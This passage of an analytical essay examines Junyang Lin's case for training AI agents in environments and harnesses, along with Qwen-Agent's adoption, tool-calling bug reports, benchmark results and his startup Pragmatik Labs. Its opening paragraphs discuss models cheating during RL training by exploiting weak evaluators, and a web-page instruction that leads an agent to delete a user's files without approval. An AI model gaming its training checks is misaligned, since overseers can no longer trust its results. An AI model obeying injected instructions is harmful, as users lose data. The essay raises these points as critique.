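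His remedies are better environment design, more robust evaluators, anti-cheating protocols and "more principled interfaces between policy and world" (the policy is the model under training). Lin names these as research areas but doesn't say how to carry them out. The checks that the Qwen3-Coder-Next team ran on its planted bugs give an idea of the work involved. The team also had to screen out agent-written test scripts that tested nothing, which supports Lin's worry about evaluators and suggests that the same problem can recur when agents help build the environments.

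When Lin writes that better tools "enlarge the attack surface", he means that they give the model more openings to exploit in training. He doesn't discuss outsiders who attack or misuse the agent, malicious instructions hidden in tool results, or human approval of actions. An agent could finish training with no habit of cheating and still obey an instruction on a web page to delete the user's files. Qwen-Agent would run that call without requiring approval. Lin's essay is about training, but these deployment risks are still relevant because he gives the harness a central place in the future of AI, and permissions and approvals belong in the harness.

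In an earlier panel discussion at AGI-Next, which Geopolitechs translated, Lin looked ahead to agents that respond to their environment instead of waiting for a human prompt, and decide for themselves what to do. He said such agents make "behavioral safety" a bigger concern than content safety. He worried less about models saying the wrong thing than doing it, and gave the deliberately extreme example of throwing a bomb into a conference venue. He compared developing such agents to raising a child, who needs good values as well as abilities.

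The comparison is not a method. In the same discussion, Lin said future agents should be "delegable", meaning a person could give one a vague instruction and leave it to work for a long time. Checking individual actions is both most useful and most inconvenient in that situation.

### How well the argument holds up

Alibaba's own experiments support Lin's case for training in environments fairly well. RL on programming and multi-turn tool tasks raised smaller models' scores considerably, whereas General RL barely changed Qwen3-32B's BFCL score. This is what one would expect if task quality matters as much as Lin believes, although the models and tests also differed.

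None of these experiments tests Lin's broader claim that thinking with tools is "simply more useful than isolated thinking". A test would have to give the same model the same problems with and without tools. Tools would obviously help with a weather forecast or a broken program. Lin also expects them to help with very hard mathematics, where the benefit is less obvious, but he gives no data.

Some evidence suggests that long tasks are hard for the reasons he gives. 凤凰网's *林俊旸官宣Pragmatik Labs* (2026), a user-submitted commentary on a Chinese news portal and so not the most reliable source, describes OSWorld 2.0, a test that Lin helped to develop. The test has 108 realistic computer tasks, which take people a median of 1.6 hours. The best model at the time, August 2026 or earlier, fully completed about a fifth of them. The commentary attributes the failures to forgotten constraints, missed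 information, guessing and the lack of a final check, and says that clicking the right buttons was no longer the bottleneck.

Other speakers at AGI-Next had raised problems for the argument two months before Lin published it. Geopolitechs quotes the computer scientist Yang Qiang as saying that errors compound exponentially when agents are chained together. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and nothing repairs mistakes, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Lin would presumably answer that agentic thinking includes noticing failures and revising the plan. If the agents repair nine in ten mistakes, the chain succeeds about 90% of the time. The success of a long chain therefore depends heavily on whether agents can recognise their own mistakes, which adding more agents to a harness doesn't guarantee.

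Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, gave more weight to the model. He said that in business use, stronger models complete more tasks, and that good pre-training and post-training produce stronger models. Yet he also said that the tools and context around a coding model make it productive, and that better deployment could multiply returns ten or a hundred times even if models stopped improving. Lin told the panel that he believed in the "model as product", which is hard to reconcile with an essay that attributes so much of the intelligence to the harness.

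The essay is most convincing about environments. The best evidence in Qwen's work for its argument about the harness is that coding skills transfer poorly between frameworks, which falls far short of showing that an arrangement of several agents will be the main source of intelligence.

Computing power is another difficulty. Tang Jie, founder of the AI company Zhipu, told the same panel that repeatedly retraining the base model and rerunning RL isn't efficient, and that the field should measure how much intelligence it gains per unit of resources. Answering a different question, Lin said RL was still in its early days and far from fully scaled. But he estimated, in ChinaTalk's translation, that American computing capacity might exceed China's by one or two orders of magnitude, and said that meeting existing commitments alone used up most of his side's capacity. If the edge does move to large-scale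 training in environments, the labs with the most computing power may gain it.

### What this means for open weights

If the edge lies in environments and harnesses, then releasing weights shares less of it. This is an inference that Lin doesn't draw in the essay, and it needs some qualification. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the benefit of what the model learned in its environments, but not the means to repeat that training for their own tools.

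A lab can publish its harness too, as Alibaba did with Qwen-Agent. Environments are harder to share usefully. The students in Lin's story could run their experiments on a 1.8-billion-parameter model, but few of them could run 20,000 programming environments at once, even if they had the code. Outsiders with only the weights would also struggle to tell which shortcuts the training had rewarded.

### Pragmatik Labs

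After leaving Alibaba, Lin described himself on his website as an independent researcher interested in agents that decide when to think and when to call tools. On 12 August 2026 he announced Pragmatik Labs, a company to build them. China Daily's *Ex-Alibaba Qwen engineer launches new AI startup in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the company's main Chinese entity was registered on 13 May. The name Pragmatik refers to pragmatics, the study of meaning in context, which first drew Lin to linguistics.

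The company's stated aim is "Agents for digital and physical worlds". 凤凰网's *林俊旸官宣AI创企语用科技！腾讯投了，做Agent* (2026) describes the company's website, which follows the essay closely. It starts with systems that reason, use tools, learn from feedback and coordinate their actions. Digital agents would do knowledge work and run industrial workflows, while physical agents would carry out long tasks in real surroundings. The company plans to put its research into use early and use the results to guide the next round of research. It is recruiting people to build "superintelligence" of long-term value to humanity.

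The physical side of Lin's argument is newer than the rest, though he had set up a robotics team within Qwen by October 2025. At AGI-Next, according to Geopolitechs, he said that agents might solve on-screen tasks within the year and that the more exciting work of the next three to five years would combine agents with robots. His example was drug discovery, where simulations aren't enough and a person or robot has to do the experiment.

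Dina notes that the first backers included Tencent, two large venture capital firms and a fund financed entirely by the Shanghai government. TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief’s Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the company's valuation had risen from $2 billion to $5 billion by November 2026.

It is unclear whether Pragmatik will release weights. 凤凰网's *千问前负责人另起炉灶，腾讯、高榕押注下一代智能体* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, connects Lin's departure from Alibaba with doubts inside the company about open source, which he had long championed. 凤凰网's *前千问负责人林俊旸杀回来了* (2026) attributes his departure to disagreements over direction and a reorganisation, and adds that Alibaba's chief executive promised at the time to stick with open models. Lin's record suggests that the new company will release weights, but press accounts of its launch mention no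 commitment to do so, and 虎嗅网's *上海抢走林俊旸* (2026) found neither a product nor any model specifications on the company's website in August.

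## What developers and outside testers found

### How widely developers use Qwen-Agent

Developers outside Alibaba have been building on Qwen-Agent since 2024. In December of that year, a package listing showed 4,457 GitHub stars and 2,901 weekly downloads. By 7 November 2026, it had about 17,300 stars and 1,800 forks, according to Star History's *QwenLM/Qwen-Agent*. A star is roughly a bookmark, and a fork is a developer's own copy of the code. DepScope, a site that tracks software packages, lists 96,411 weekly downloads for Qwen-Agent 0.0.34, about 33 times the 2024 figure.

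These counts are weak evidence of use. People star a project when it's in the news and may never install it. Qwen-Agent reached second place on GitHub's trending list on 2 May 2025, just after Qwen3 came out, and again on 7 March 2026, the month Lin left. Download counts include automatic downloads, so a company that rebuilds its software a hundred times a day can add hundreds of downloads without any new users. Directory listings can also be wrong. TypingMind, a chat application, lists Qwen-Agent as an MCP server with "0 available tools", although the framework connects to such servers and isn't one.

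A public notebook from OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running models on Intel hardware, compresses Qwen2-7B and runs it on an ordinary processor by default. It gives the model three tools, which generate images, fetch the weather and search Wikipedia. One suggested request is for a picture of Big Ben based on the current weather in London, so the model has to check the weather before generating the image. The notebook shows that a small model can do this on a PC, but it is a tutorial with a few easy requests and doesn't test reliability.

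None of this settles whether most people who build agents on Qwen models use Qwen-Agent, but my best reading of the evidence is that they don't.

  

Qwen's documentation offers vLLM as an alternative. Most of the bug reports below come from people running the models in other software. Alibaba Cloud promotes Qwen3.7-Max, a May 2026 model, for its "native compatibility with mainstream agent harnesses".

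Alibaba's coding agent, Qwen Code, has also overtaken the older Qwen-Agent in some respects. By April 2026, nine months after its first release, it had 22,166 stars and 498,793 downloads a month, according to Ecosyste.ms' *@qwen-code/qwen-code*. Its downloads are only slightly above Qwen-Agent's, but there is better evidence that people use it for actual work. Amplifying's *Qwen Code* attributes about 99,000 contributions on public GitHub to the agent as of June 2026, and ranks it 13th among 40 command-line agents.

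Qwen-Agent looks close to dormant. In an August 2026 copy of the README, the newest entry was from 16 February, when Alibaba released Qwen3.5 and Lin still worked there. DepScope lists the same date for version 0.0.34, though this may be when the site updated its listing. Star History recorded no new code in the week to 7 November, but one week is weak evidence, and the team may have made small fixes between February and November.

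Releases had already slowed before Lin left, so his departure isn't to blame for all this. The team published 25 versions in the project's first 14 months and only nine more after that, up to 0.0.34. Outsiders had also contributed little code. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / qwenlm / qwen-agent issue stats*, from August 2025, shows 263 people reporting problems or asking questions but only 28 proposing changes, of which the project had merged 24. If the Qwen team moves on, the framework will have few experienced maintainers.

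### A model that ignored its tool

Soon after Qwen3's release, the developer Anaudia reported a tool-use failure in *Qwen3 not Using Tools in Complex Prompts Unlike QwQ-32B*, discussion 20 on the Hugging Face page for Qwen3-235B. Anaudia wanted a model to read hospital discharge reports and assign each a primary diagnosis code from ICD-10-GM, the German version of an international classification of diseases. QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, had done this smoothly through Qwen-Agent. With the same prompt and set-up, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B often replied that they couldn't use any tools and would make an educated guess.

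The long system prompt explained how to choose a primary diagnosis, worked through five examples, and listed the chapters and subchapters of the classification. The reports added around 8,000 tokens. The model's only tool took a subchapter number and returned the codes in it. The model needed this tool because, according to the prompt, the 2025 codes differed substantially from earlier editions, so a code guessed from memory could look plausible but be out of date.

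A mismatched parser is unlikely to be the cause here, because Anaudia had started vLLM without its tool parser, as the Qwen-Agent README recommends for Qwen3. The prompt is a more likely cause. The user's message contained instructions to reason step by step and put the final code in a box, a format familiar from maths problems, and the published part of the prompt contained no instruction to use the tool. But Anaudia later added an explicit reminder to use the tool frequently, and the model still almost never called it more than once.

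Over several replies, the Qwen team said it had run the script on a made-up discharge report and Qwen3-32B had called the tool correctly, and it recommended sampling settings that Anaudia was already using. It then suggested moving the long instructions to the start of the user's message, or shortening them and adding the text back gradually to find the problem. The first suggestion makes sense because Qwen-Agent puts tool descriptions in the system message, where a long prompt might make the model overlook them. The thread doesn't show whether it helped.

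Anaudia then ran a few hundred test cases. With the complex system prompt and a single turn, QwQ-32B called the tool correctly 81% of the time and Qwen3 69%. On questions that mostly needed three or more calls, QwQ-32B based its answer on the tool's output 76% of the time and Qwen3 47%.

These are one person's results on private data, and the post doesn't specify which size of Qwen3 produced them. If there were about 100 cases per model in each setting, chance could occasionally produce the 12-point gap but would be very unlikely to produce the 29-point one. The larger gap also fits Qwen3-8B's weak multi-turn scores before the AgenticQwen training.

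### Model, template or server?

Many other complaints describe the same symptom, a failed tool call, but have different causes. The most informative reports come from people who changed only one component.

In *v18 broken tool calling*, a user of the coding agent OpenCode reported a problem with a chat template that a volunteer had repaired for Qwen models. With version 18 of the template, the model couldn't call any tools, and pieces of the calls appeared in the visible text. Version 16 worked perfectly, so the volunteer's changes almost certainly introduced a new fault.

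One developer was running a voice agent on Qwen3-32B through the cloud service Groq. When the model requested a tool called `end_call`, the agent read the JSON aloud instead of hanging up. The request quoted in *Qwen model speaking tool call JSON out loud instead of executing* is well formed, so some software between the model and the speaker had failed to recognise it. The thread doesn't establish whether this was Groq's server or the plugin that connected to it. One suggested fix was to force the model to use a tool, which might avoid the symptom but is awkward for an agent that spends most of its time talking.

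In *Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B on vLLM*, allanchan339 (2026) describes problems that seem to come more from the model itself. After spending weeks stabilising Qwen3.5 for agent work, the developer tried Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with the same parser and template. That combination was still the most stable option, but the newer model was more prone than Qwen3.5-27B to reasoning loops and to malformed calls that interrupted long runs, so the developer kept the older model as the default. The comparison doesn't show that Qwen3.6 is a worse generation, because the two models also differ in design and the 35B model uses only 3 billion parameters at a time.

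In *Why do Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 fail at simple file editing?*, a user found that both models failed to call OpenCode's editing tools through Groq, while OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B succeeded. The two models may have written bad calls, or the server may have mishandled their formats. Telling which would require the raw output.

Bug reports show that open weights give developers more parts to get wrong. The model's maker usually handles the template and parser for developers who use its API, while those who download the model have to get both right themselves, though they can also inspect and replace them. The reports can't provide a failure rate, because people rarely report successes.

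### Independent tests

Testers who run many models through the same tasks give a better idea of how Qwen compares. In GDPval-AA, a test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, models work as agents on professional tasks and produce files. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that each model attempts the current version's 220 tasks once, and a panel of judges compares the submissions in pairs. Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

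In January 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking had improved on its preview version but still trailed every peer compared except MiniMax-M2.1. It used about 86 million output tokens to complete the firm's wider set of tests, compared with about 30 million for the preview.

Qwen3.8-Max did much better that August. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports a GDPval-AA rating of 1,739, behind only Claude Fable 5 at 1,743 and Claude Opus 5 at 1,846. On the usual Elo scale, judges would prefer Opus 5's work to Qwen's about 65% of the time and would split about evenly between Fable 5 and Qwen.

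Qwen3.8-Max also came first on τ³-Banking, a test in which simulated customers make banking requests, with a score of 51.3%. Nearly half its attempts still failed, which is too many for a bank to let an agent handle such requests alone.

The gains were expensive. These are the results on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests at the time:

| Model, August 2026 | Index score | Cost per task |
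|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 60 | $0.86 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | $1.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57 | $2.03 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 57 | $0.40 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 47 | $0.54 |

Qwen3.8-Max had a low price per token but wrote so many tokens that it cost more to use than Kimi K3, its main open rival, which also performed better. That cost gives customers a practical reason to share Lin's doubts about long reasoning.

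All these tests reward finished work, so they don't resolve the worries about malicious instructions in tool results.

### What observers made of the turn to agents

DeepLearning.AI praised Qwen3-Coder in *Qwen3’s Agentic Advance* in July 2025, writing that agentic performance was "driving the next wave of AI progress." It hoped to learn more about how the team had achieved the model's results, as Alibaba hadn't disclosed the training data and methods. In Alibaba's own tests, Qwen3-Coder solved 67% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, within 100 turns. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 68%.

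The publication was more critical of Qwen3.8-Max, calling it disappointing that the downloadable version lacked some of the capabilities of the version on Alibaba's servers. It liked the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which can run on a laptop, but found that the model sometimes seemed to overthink.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that open models had only recently become useful for this kind of work. They wrote that nobody had used DeepSeek-R1 for anything economically valuable, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, both from Chinese competitors of Alibaba, could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue.

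Alibaba's sales descriptions have stayed close to Lin's definition of agentic thinking. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that Qwen3.8-Max "doesn't just follow a fixed plan" and improves through feedback loops.

### Open models in late 2026

Lin had left by the time Qwen released its models after March 2026, from Qwen3.6 to Qwen4-Max. Their results aren't his, though some of his team's work carried over, since Qwen describes Qwen3.8 as built on the architecture of Qwen3.5.

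Qwen3.8-Max was the first of Alibaba's top-tier Max models released with open weights. The download has 2.4 trillion parameters, so few teams can run it themselves. It also handles only text and lacks the full million-token context, and both are serious losses for an agent. Qwen3.8-27B keeps all its capabilities and has a more permissive licence.

Alibaba then kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed when it launched the model on 16 November, but it has promised to open smaller Qwen4 models, as EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026) reports. The coding results in that headline are Alibaba's own, and Qwen4-Max came first on only four of the 16 benchmarks it published, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led on the others. The new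 model does seem to address the cost problem, since Alibaba's figures for an internal set of office tasks show the cost per task falling from $4.43 to $1.67.

That leaves Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, as the strongest open rival. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports especially large improvements on work involving repeated coding, tool use and debugging. The model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Kimi K3 scored 60 in August, but Artificial Analysis changed the tests in between, so the lower score doesn't mean K3.1 Pro is weaker.

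How far open models trail the best closed ones depends on the measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between a closed model reaching a given score and an open one matching it. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A day later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi about 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index. In April, the gap between the best open and closed models was six points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The tests have changed since then, so it isn't safe to conclude that the gap has doubled.

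Even a three-month lag can mean a large difference in ability, because closed models improved so fast in 2026. The index mixes agent tasks with tests of knowledge and science, so the gap in tool use alone could be smaller or larger than the overall gap.
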